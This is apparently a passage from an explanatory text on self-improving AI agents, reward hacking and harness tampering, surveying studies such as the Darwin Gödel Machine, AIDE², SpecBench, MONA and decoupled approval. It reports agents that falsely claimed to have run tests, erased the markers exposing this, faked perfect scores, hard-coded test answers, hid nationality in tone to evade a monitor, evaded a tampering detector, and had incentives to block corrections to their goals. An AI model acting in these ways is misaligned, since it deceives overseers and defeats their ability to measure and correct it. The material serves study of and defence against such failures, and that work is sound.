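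After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying language models did not change, so the gains came from the harness. For example, the system found better tools for editing files and managing long inputs. It also outperformed a version in which the original agent made all the changes and one that always built on the latest agent. The Decoder reported that the improvements carried over to other language models and to programming languages such as Rust and Go, so they were not specific to one test.

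But some changes gamed the score. Agents sometimes falsely claimed to have run tests on their code, and the system developed ways to detect this. The Decoder reported that in some cases it instead removed the markers that exposed such claims, which makes an agent look more honest without making it more honest. The problem also occurs outside research prototypes, since OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

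The Darwin Gödel Machine still had a fixed part, which turned test results into instructions for the next change. Its design was also based on the assumption that as an agent gets better at its tasks, it gets better at modifying itself. This is plausible for coding tasks, but an agent that learned to write better poetry would not necessarily be better at editing its own code.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction by combining the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into one program that can edit all of itself. Their system, HyperAgents, matched the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains on Polyglot, though no part of it was designed specifically for coding. It also improved at reviewing papers and writing rewards for simulated robots, including on test tasks it had not used during the search.

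HyperAgents learned to keep a memory of past attempts and to track their performance, neither of which the designers had built in. These methods transferred when the experimenters moved agents from the paper and robot tasks to grading mathematics solutions. The agents still produced good new agents, and nearly all the benefit came from the part that proposes changes. Zhang and colleagues note that they kept the evaluation fixed and, in their main experiments, the method for choosing parents too. Their results show improvement within those limits, but not yet improvement that speeds itself up.

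### An audit of the changes

Scores alone don't show how many changes were like the removed markers. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) therefore examines the changes themselves, using material that the developers of five systems released. It defines *harness tampering* by the job in the loop that a change affects, such as scoring or record-keeping, and the obligation it breaks. In one example, most of the change is harmless, but two lines replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score before the system saves the result.

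A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each round's changes and listed the lines it classified as tampering. The systems included ADAS, in which a fixed agent writes new agents; AFlow, which searches for better sequences of model calls; and ScientistOne, which does automated research. ScientistOne does not evolve its own harness, but its agents can change their working environment.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round | Findings carried by the final best agent |
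|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | no traceable ancestry |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The reliability of these figures depends on the auditor, Luna. Wang and colleagues tested it by having another model plant pairs of edits in real changes. Both edits in a pair were in the same place and seemed to have the same purpose, but only one was tampering. Luna found 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. They chose Luna partly because it was cheap. The most sensitive auditor found 86.7% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits, but cost about 30 times as much.

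Luna's error rates are per edit, while the first column of the table counts rounds, and one round can include many edits. Suppose a round contains ten harmless edits that look as suspicious as the planted ones. If the auditor's errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one is 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or about 48%. False alarms could therefore account for many of the flagged rounds.

Missed tampering has the opposite effect. If a round contains m edits that are tampering and n harmless ones that look suspicious, the expected number of findings is

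0.749m + 0.063n

The Darwin Gödel Machine had 1.18 findings per round. That implies about 1.6 real cases per round if n is 0 and about 0.7 if n is 10. If n is 19, false alarms alone would account for all the findings. The planted harmless edits were designed to resemble tampering, so ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms. The audit is good evidence that suspicious changes are common in these systems, but the percentages could be much too high or too low. AFlow's low rate shows that Luna doesn't flag everything, though a system that makes smaller changes would also get fewer false alarms.

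A finding also isn't necessarily a successful cheat, because the definition doesn't depend on what the agent was trying to do or whether its score went up. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned code that evaluates results, but the official evaluation was fixed, so these edits didn't necessarily affect the scores that guided the search.

The last column matters because later agents inherit these edits, so an early mistake that nobody removes can affect everything a system builds later. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some flagged edits appeared in the first ten rounds and were still there after 80 or more. Their survival doesn't show that they helped the agents win, since a bad edit can survive just because it was in the same agent as a good one. A harmless edit that Luna flagged by mistake can survive the same way.

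### Selection by a private grade

AIDE², a system from Weco AI, decides which changes to keep using a different score from the one its agent sees while working. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops. In the inner loop, an agent tries to improve some code, such as a program that trains a model, and sees a public score after each attempt. When its budget runs out, it submits one solution, which the system grades on private data. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code. The system keeps the rewrite only if it raises the average private grade.

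The inner agent has no access to the private grade, so it can't tailor its solutions to that grade. Every version also gets the same amount of money for each task, to cover both the language model and running the code, so a higher grade means more success at the same cost.

In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A production agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Of two more runs, one kept two rewrites and the other kept four.

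Some of the changes simplified the agent's description of its own work. The original agent included every earlier attempt and its output in each request to the language model, so some requests grew too long for the model to accept. The final agent included only a short summary of the starting code and the most recent attempts. By the end of a run, its requests were typically one-seventh as long as the original agent's on one benchmark and about one-fiftieth as long on two others. The final agent also switched between five general strategies when progress stalled, whereas the original agent always worked on its highest-scoring attempt.

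The best of 100 noisy grades will usually be too high, just as the luckiest of 1,000 equal policies looked better than the rest. There was also a flaw in the grading. On one task, the private scoring program crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The repair was sensible, but it means that the agent's code had reached the private grading. It could also have raised the grade without improving any solutions. The following tests are better evidence because they played no part in choosing the agents:

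| Test | Original agent | Final agent | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| Reward hacking (lower is better) | 55% | 32% | 39% |

The final agent beat the original on every test. It clearly beat the human-engineered agent at programming contests and roughly matched it on the next two tests. The forecasting result comes from only three runs of a single task, so it may be less impressive than it looks.

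For the last row, agents had to speed up *kernels*, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics processor. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran by itself. The experimenters then put the kernels into programs that train real models. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster by itself but, in training, crashed or lost over half of that gain. This definition also includes legitimate optimisations that work only in isolation.

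The test used 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, so the rate fell from 21 of them to 12. The human-engineered agent had 15, and a difference of three could easily be luck. Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which rewrites caused the fall. One possible cause is an instruction, added during the run, reminding the model that private tests will be run on its solutions and that they should work generally.

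Across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score. A loop that used the public score would have favoured them. Some of them may have lost on the private grade by chance, because the grades are noisy.

Srikanth and colleagues also used AIDE² to test whether a better agent is better at improving itself, by letting an improved agent run the outer loop. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a web page from one of the organisations behind that system, presents higher coding scores as a sign that this is so. In the AIDE² test, the improved agent averaged a grade of 0.780 over three runs, and the human-engineered agent averaged 0.782 over another three. The improved agent did about as well at producing improvements, but three runs are too few to show whether it was any better.

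### Comparing the two designs

These results and the audit don't together show that private grading prevents tampering, because the studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues counted suspicious changes inside a harness, while Srikanth and colleagues counted kernels that did badly outside the test the agent could see. Neither study applied the other's measure to its own systems. Luna's audit might find many suspicious changes in AIDE², starting with the patch to the scoring program, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents might do well on the kernel test.

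AIDE² also used newer language models than the Darwin Gödel Machine. It discarded every rewrite that didn't raise the grade, so its final agent inherited only seven rewrites. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept every working agent as a possible parent. The systems differ less in the secrecy of their tests than it seems, because the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents never saw the results of the official tests when they worked on Polyglot either. In both systems, the agent that proposed changes could study earlier results.

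AIDE² shows that a system can select its own rewrites by a score, for many rounds, without becoming more prone to reward hacking on other tasks. To find out whether using a private score was the reason, researchers would have to run the same loop twice from the same starting agent, selecting by the public score in one run and the private score in the other, and then apply both measures to the results.

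### What a visible test selects

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the same company, gives clearer evidence of the damage that a visible score can do. It set coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small parser to a whole operating system. The agents could see tests of each required feature. Hidden tests used the same features in combination, which the instructions also required. The benchmark measures reward hacking as the difference between the scores on the visible and hidden tests.

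In one run, the agent had to write a C compiler. The search first found a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later found a program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected the second program because it used only the visible score, whereas selecting by the hidden score would have kept the real compiler.

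Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. For this reason, one database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. "Reward hacking" may be a harsh name for this, but the developer would be misled in the same way. The problem was worse for larger tasks. The largest gap between visible and hidden test scores was 21 percentage points among tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with over 25,000. Size explains only part of the gap, since results varied widely between tasks of similar length.

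Adding more visible tests reduced the difference between visible and hidden test results in some cases. Including tests that combined features cut the difference for the database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points for the C compiler. Human supervision doesn't remove the difference either. A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human guidance, using a standard set of tests, passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, which the standard tests didn't check.

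An earlier version of the work, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, reported reward hacking in 73.8% of attempts to speed up kernels and 46.8% of attempts at programming contests. These figures aren't comparable with AIDE²'s 55% and 32%, because the earlier version counted a kernel as reward hacking only if it brought no gain at all in real training, and its agents had 100 steps to search instead of 20. Longer searches widened the gap between the apparent and real success rates on the kernel tasks, from 26.4 percentage points after ten steps to 57.8 after 100.

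The appendix also reports a test of whether agents could detect their own reward hacking. After each significant jump in the visible score, the agent reviewed its recent work for signs of it. These reviews lowered the rate of reward hacking from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernel tasks but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on the programming contests.

Lenat's remedy was to protect some code from changes. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, likewise can't modify its evaluator. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for more than 2,300 experiments. It found new results that led to several published papers, but reward hacking was still a frequent problem. In one case, an evolved program created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it, a term the unmodified evaluator relied on.

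A second model that checked for known loopholes before each experiment helped, but new loopholes kept appearing. The mathematicians usually ran a short experiment, looked at pictures of the results and corrected the scoring before running a longer one. Bäuerle and colleagues often learned what they had failed to specify only by seeing how a program exploited the omission.

### When stored lessons become shortcuts

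An agent can also change its behaviour without editing any code, by writing down lessons for later use. Soar similarly stored the results of its searches. A lesson can save a lot of work, but it causes trouble if it is too general.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer-service agent that kept a record of its conversations and ratings. It behaved safely for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with high ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers jumped. Its goal was still to help customers, but it had picked up an easy rule for getting high ratings instead.

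To test this more widely, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose an action that fitted the history but harmed somebody's interests in more than 60% of cases. In one medical case, the agent responded to a gunshot victim by offering reassurance and advising them to breathe deeply. Without the stored history, no model gave an unsafe answer. The researchers wrote the histories to contain a tempting shortcut, so these rates show how easily such a shortcut can mislead a model, not how often agents would develop one in ordinary use.

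Adding a note that memories were "for reference only" lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4%. Under this note, a stored lesson is evidence about what to do, and the agent should weigh it against the present case.

Stored lessons can also change behaviour that they don't cover. After a coding agent went through a set of software problems three times and stored the strategies that worked, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. AFlow had a similar problem, although it had the fewest findings per round in the tampering audit. After it optimised a sequence of model calls for a coding test, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new sequence, which looked harmless, produced three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which could be the most dangerous one when the request was harmful.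 The score measured only coding, so the search didn't penalise this change.

In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) added an outside supervisor to systems that train on tasks they set themselves. The supervisor, a separate language model, reviews the tasks, reasoning and results. It points out errors and risks without giving correct answers, and a summary of its comments goes into the instructions for the next round of training.

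They tested it partly on R-Zero, which treats its solver's most common answer as correct. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter model resisted the shortcuts in Shao and colleagues' memory test 61.0% of the time. After ordinary R-Zero training, this fell to 34.1%. Fixed safety instructions raised it only to 43.9%, but with the supervisor it reached 73.2%, higher than before training. Average coding accuracy was 64.6% with the supervisor and 65.5% with ordinary R-Zero.

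The benefit varied between models. A smaller R-Zero model recovered most, but not all, of its loss, and a 3-billion-parameter coding model trained with the Absolute Zero method resisted the shortcuts equally often with and without the supervisor. The memory test is also small. If it has about 40 cases, as in the original study, each case changes the result by about 2.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little. The large improvement in the 8-billion-parameter model is probably real, though.

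## Ways to keep the goal fixed while the rules change

A supervisor can object to a harmful change once a system has made it. A stricter design would let the system make only changes it has first shown to be improvements. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes the strictest version, in which the system must prove that a rewrite is better by its current utility function before making it.

The machine starts with a program for acting in the world, a second program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms describing its hardware, its own code, its utility function and whatever the designers know about the environment. The search program looks for a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that switching to it now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine switches, even if the rewrite replaces the search program itself.

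Before changing its code, the machine must also prove that leaving the code alone would be no better, since it could keep searching and perhaps find a better change later. It therefore doesn't simply adopt the first small improvement it finds. The utility function takes computation time into account, so a rewrite that only makes the machine faster can qualify.

Such proofs are rarely available. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited time must ignore some real improvements. A machine with limited time also misses those whose proofs it can't find soon enough. In practice, missing facts are probably a bigger obstacle than either. To adopt its 40 rules, the parcel sorter would have to prove that they send enough parcels to the right bins. That depends on what people post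 next month, which can't be derived from axioms about hardware. The designers could add an axiom that future parcels will resemble past ones, but the proof would then be only as reliable as that guess.

A proof also protects only the goal as the designers wrote it. Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the expected total of the machine's reward inputs. In one of his example axioms, the total rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. A rewrite that provably made those bits arrive more often would meet the proof requirement, whether or not the machine had done the work the bits were supposed to signal.

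*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical certificate. Its framework separates the process that proposes changes from the tests that confirm them, and limits the risk of error over a whole series of changes. This guarantee is weaker than a proof because the system will sometimes accept a bad change or reject a good one. Reducing both kinds of error takes more testing.

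### A diagram of reward tampering

A test is no use if the system can change the score the test relies on. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal diagrams to work out when an agent has a reason to tamper with the score. In these diagrams, squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles are everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

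An agent can have an instrumental incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward, as with the recommender and its users' opinions. Such a path doesn't guarantee the incentive, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

In an ordinary task, the path runs from the action to the next state of the world and from there to the reward. If the agent can also change the program that calculates its reward, there is a second path:

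action → later reward function → later reward

An agent that maximises the reward it will receive can take either path, but its designers benefit only from the first. The agent gains nothing from the second if its reward function already gives every state the maximum reward.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. Passing the user's square corrects the mistake. The agent can also stand on either of two other squares to flip the sign of the reward for rocks or diamonds. A standard agent does best by making both rewards positive and collecting everything.

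The proposed remedy is to judge every plan by the reward function the agent has when it makes the plan, just as Marian could judge the second day by the goal she had on the first. Later reward functions then no longer count towards the total directly, so the agent gains nothing by making them generous. But they can still affect what the agent does later, which leaves a longer path:

action → later reward function → later action → later state → reward

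Whether the agent uses this path depends on how it plans. A *TI-considering* agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) predicts that a new reward function would change its later behaviour. It is the same kind of agent as the realistic chess agent. On the grid, it avoids both the user and the reward squares and gathers rocks. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its present reward function will guide all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user or flip the rewards, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

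For both agents, these results assume that the reward function does not affect the world directly, for instance by persuading others to cooperate, and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. The result for the TI-considering agent also assumes that the reward function reveals nothing about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might change the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

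Designers may not always choose deliberately between these two kinds of planning. Everitt and colleagues cite earlier analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore such changes, while some versions of SARSA, a similar learning method, may naturally account for them.

An agent that judges plans by its current reward function is still free to alter the information that function receives, as the chess agent could by changing its program's reports of wins. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem that needs its own design principles.

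### Asking about a different action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes decoupled approval, a training method for cases where the agent can physically alter its feedback. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate how good the other would be, including its later effects. Training uses that rating to adjust the policy.

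Suppose an agent is equally likely to work or to tamper. The supervisor gives work a 1 and tampering a 0, but carrying out the tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. These are the average ratings that training would use:

| Action | Rating the action carried out | Rating a separately drawn action |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 6 |
| Tamper | 10 | 5 |

With the usual method, tampering always gets the 10 points, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the agent tampers half the time regardless of which action it asks about. Both actions' averages therefore rise by 5, and work still averages 1 point more than tampering. The same holds for any policy, because a bonus that doesn't depend on which action the agent asks about raises every action's average equally.

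The guarantee holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every rating. It fails if the agent can raise only the ratings for tampering. It also fails if tampering replaces every rating with the same number, because the ratings then contain no information about the supervisor's views.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D room. The agent collected small apples worth 1 each and could unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10. The agent's feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

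| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action carried out (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
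| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The best decoupled agent earned about 7% less reward than an agent with secure feedback. It disturbed the blocks no more often than the secure-feedback agent, which had no incentive to touch them. Most of the improvement over standard training came from having agents maximise approval one step at a time, before decoupling was added. Without decoupling, these agents still tampered when they came across the blocks, but they didn't seek them out.

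Simply penalising bad behaviour can teach an agent to evade detection. The detector caught nearly every episode of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but the agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time and went undetected in 46% of episodes.

The supervisor in this experiment was unusually good because its ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. A person rating the same actions would misjudge their later effects more often.

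### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed the one-step part of this idea. MONA stands for *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by its reward and all the rewards that follow:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA judges it only by its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, a₁, which estimates how useful the action will be later:

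r₁ + a₁

The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer. Training doesn't count later rewards toward the present action, so it gives the agent no incentive to set up a trick that would raise its reward later. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

This is a kind of reward shaping. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas MONA is meant to change it whenever the best policy under ordinary training is a trick that takes several steps.

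In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then code to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass, for example because they all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code, even though both methods used the same rewards for each step.

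For example, suppose a model earns a reward of 0.1 for writing either thorough or easy tests, and its code then earns 0.6 on thorough tests or 1 on easy ones. Ordinary training counts both rewards, so it favours easy tests, which earn 1.1 in total rather than 0.7. MONA counts only the 0.1 for writing the tests, so it favours neither kind. This removes the incentive to write easy tests, but if the overseer ignores coverage, the model has no incentive to write thorough ones either.

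A second experiment used invented loan applications. The applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. The model had to rewrite each application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the rewritten text alone. Under ordinary training, it learned to convey nationality through the text's tone. For example, it described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English rather than Welsh. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality almost never detected this. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and switching an applicant's nationality made little difference to its results.

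Farquhar and colleagues accidentally ran one version that rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. The ordinary model still hid the information in the tone, so the monitor had not taught it to do this. The researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before the experiment.

The third experiment used a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the camera would then end the episode. The agent could push both boxes in and score twice if it blocked the camera first. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original team's released data. A network with ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes and did the intended task in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

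The overseer's judgement was perfect in that comparison. When Farquhar and colleagues made it less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but it cheated again if it looked too far ahead. Even when the overseer's approval was very inaccurate, the agent performed well without cheating at some intermediate horizon. On a real task, a designer would have to find that horizon without a reliable way to detect the cheating.

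### What MONA gives up

An agent trained this way can still do better than its overseer. If approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. If approval equals the reward the best possible policy would go on to earn, the agent's policy is optimal too.

A real overseer will miss some good moves. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that first looked like a blunder but later proved brilliant. MONA probably wouldn't have taught it that move, because people couldn't see the point of it in advance. The method keeps a system from learning strategies that people don't understand, whether good or harmful. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could usually detect and fix.

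Basing approval on actual results can undo the protection it provides. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen model made the decision from the rewritten text, and the result of that decision served as approval for the text. The model in training soon learned to write in a tone that led the frozen model to use nationality in its decisions. Approval therefore has to depend on whether an action looks sensible to the overseer, even when there is better information about its consequences.

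MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could look at the expected outputs and write code that repeats them. Dividing the work into smaller steps makes each one easier to check but restricts the agent more.

Heath replaced the perfect approval on the camera grid with approval from simple trained classifiers. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that rarely achieves anything has little opportunity to cheat. Training also lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so more training could have brought back either competence or cheating.

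### When the winner is only lucky

A system that selects its own changes by their scores can overestimate how good those changes are, even if nobody has tampered with the scores. Suppose it tests 100 equally good variants, and random variation in each score has a standard deviation of 0.02, about what a 625-task test gives at a 50% success rate. The highest of the 100 scores is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the true value, so the winner looks about 0.05 better than it is. With ten variants, the average error is about 0.03, and with 1,000 it is about 0.065.

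Some variants usually are better than others. If their true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 0.02, the winner of 100 will look about 0.07 better than average but actually be about 0.035 better, because half of its apparent lead is luck. Choosing it is still sensible.

A larger test reduces this error slowly, because halving the noise takes four times as many tasks. Testing the winner again on new tasks is more efficient. The second score is still noisy, but it isn't biased upward, because it wasn't used to choose the winner.

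*MULTILOOP* (2026) describes a change that did not work on new tasks. The system adjusted a research agent's harness using only ten sample questions. One step limited the output of the agent's tools to 30,000 characters. This made the agent worse on the test set, although the same kind of optimisation helped a team of agents.

Keeping a test secret doesn't prevent this error if the system uses the test repeatedly. A system that keeps or discards each variant by its hidden score still selects variants that happen to suit those tasks. If 100 equally good variants take the same hidden test, the winner's score will be 0.05 too high even though no agent saw a question. AIDE²'s private grade stopped its inner agent from tailoring solutions to the grade, but the outer loop still used that grade to choose among 99 rewrites.

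A stricter threshold for accepting changes reduces the risk of accepting useless ones. If each test has a 5% chance of accepting a useless change, 100 independent tests have a 99.4% chance of accepting at least one. To keep the total risk to 5%, a system can allow each test a risk of only 0.05%. With noise of 0.02 and a known baseline, a variant must then beat the baseline by about 0.066 instead of 0.033, so the system will also reject more real improvements. This calculation doesn't hold if earlier results on the same tasks influenced later variants, in which case the system needs new tasks.

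### Conditions for accepting a change

A change that fixes one kind of failure can cause others. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, worked out when the gains are certain to outweigh the losses. Let Z be the share of tasks that the present agent fails. The effect of a change on average reward is

L + (1 − Z) × average change on tasks that used to succeed

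where L is the contribution from tasks that used to fail, which is Z times their average improvement. The same task can count partly on each side, since an agent may succeed at it on some attempts and fail on others.

Let D be the average size of the change on tasks that used to succeed, counting rises and falls alike. If D is at most δ, the change is certain to be an improvement whenever

L > (1 − Z) × δ

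Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks, and a new harness raises its success rate on those tasks by 40 percentage points. Then L is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If D is at most 0.10, the worst possible loss on the other tasks is 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07, so the agent gains at least 0.05 overall. If D could be as high as 0.20, the loss could reach 0.14, and the change might make the agent worse overall.

Nobody knows these quantities exactly, so the proposed rule also subtracts the possible errors. Suppose the estimate of L could be off by 0.01, that of D by 0.03 and that of Z by 0.005. The guaranteed gain falls to

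0.12 − 0.01 − 0.705 × 0.13 ≈ 0.018

With high probability, the real gain is at least this large. If the total risk of error over a series of changes is small enough, the guaranteed gains also add up, even though each new agent proposes the next change.

Getting errors this small requires a huge amount of testing. Under the paper's basic bound, estimating an agent's success rate on a single task to within 0.05 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 runs. Estimating it to within 0.005 takes a hundred times as many.

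Too few runs also make harmless changes look large. If two identical agents each solve a task half the time and attempt it three times, their measured success rates will differ by 0.31 on average. A strict limit on D would reject changes that had no effect.

The guarantee also requires the reward and the mix of tasks that users bring to stay the same, even after the agent changes. The failures that prompted a change can't also serve as evidence for it. After adopting a change, the system must collect new test data, because the old records describe the previous agent's failures and have already helped to choose its successor. A permanent hidden test set doesn't meet this requirement.

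The reward also has to be close to what the designers want. Cai and colleagues show that if the reward can be wrong by up to ε on any task, the guaranteed gain falls by 2ε. In the example above, an error of 0.009 would remove the whole guarantee. If an agent can tamper with its score so that a complete failure counts as a complete success, ε is 1 and no gain is guaranteed.

Strict acceptance can also stop progress. The rule counts the full allowed change in old successes as a possible loss, so an agent near a perfect score has too little left to gain to offset it. For example, if an agent succeeds at 90% of its tasks and δ is 0.10, the rule can't accept any improvement once the estimation errors total 0.01. A second rule avoids this limit by measuring each candidate's actual losses, but gains still shrink as the agent gets better, and smaller gains take more runs to tell from noise.

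Cai and colleagues tested the approach on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, with 288 attempts to improve a harness. In a separate check, about a third met the targets of an L of at least 0.05 and a D of at most 0.50. Only two passed validation and entered use. But by the paper's condition, meeting those targets shows that a change helps overall only if the agent fails more than 90% of its tasks.

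At least one rejected change was probably a real improvement. Its estimated L was 0.146, well above the target, but with only 48 validation tasks, the true value could have been as low as 0.038. New runs later showed, with 95% confidence, that the change raised success on a fixed set of 56 tasks by at least 5.6 percentage points.

### When the protected goal is wrong

Acceptance tests keep the measure of success fixed so that a system can compare changes fairly. If the measure is wrong, they also keep the error in place. For example, if the parcel sorter's reward function uses an out-of-date list of postcodes, every test will favour the rules that follow the old list most accurately.

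While the list sits on a computer that the sorter can't reach, its designers can correct it. A conflict arises when the sorter can anticipate the correction and act to prevent it. A Gödel machine would evaluate the new list by its present utility function, so it would have an incentive to block the correction if it could prove that a suitable rewrite would block it. A TI-considering agent would have the same incentive without needing a proof, just as it avoided the user on the grid.

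A TI-ignoring agent accepts the new list, but for the same reason it doesn't protect a correct one. A software fault or a vandal could change its reward function as easily as the designers could. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

An agent that ignores future corrections also prepares badly for them. If the sorter's present function rewards it for destroying parcels with unknown postcodes, it will destroy them today, even if it has been told the new list arrives tomorrow. An agent that took the new list into account, without trying to prevent it, would keep the parcels.

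MONA is a partial solution because its training gives an agent no incentive to control what its designers later approve, or to stop them from changing their minds. But Farquhar and colleagues note that a model may still try to do this for other reasons, such as a character it acquired elsewhere.

Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. A *direct learning* agent treats what the designers want as an unknown fact and their instructions as evidence about it. On the grid, it goes straight to the user to find out whether to gather rocks or diamonds. It has no reason to falsify the evidence, because a false answer wouldn't change what the user wants. However, its incentive to get more evidence could become a problem if it started interrogating people against their will.

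Designers also have to give such an agent a model of how people's instructions relate to their wishes. The agent can't learn this model from experience because it never observes the intended reward directly. If the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

A related design avoids specifying that model. The agent predicts what reward function the user would have given it if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and waiting. The agent then gains nothing by manipulating the real user. But it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case, including one prompted by something the agent actually did.

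If a message arrives with a new list of postcodes, the sorter could accept the list regardless of who sent it, or reject it because it scores lower under the old list. It could also check whether its designers would have sent the message. That seems the best option, but a sorter that is wrong about its designers may reject a message that would correct it.
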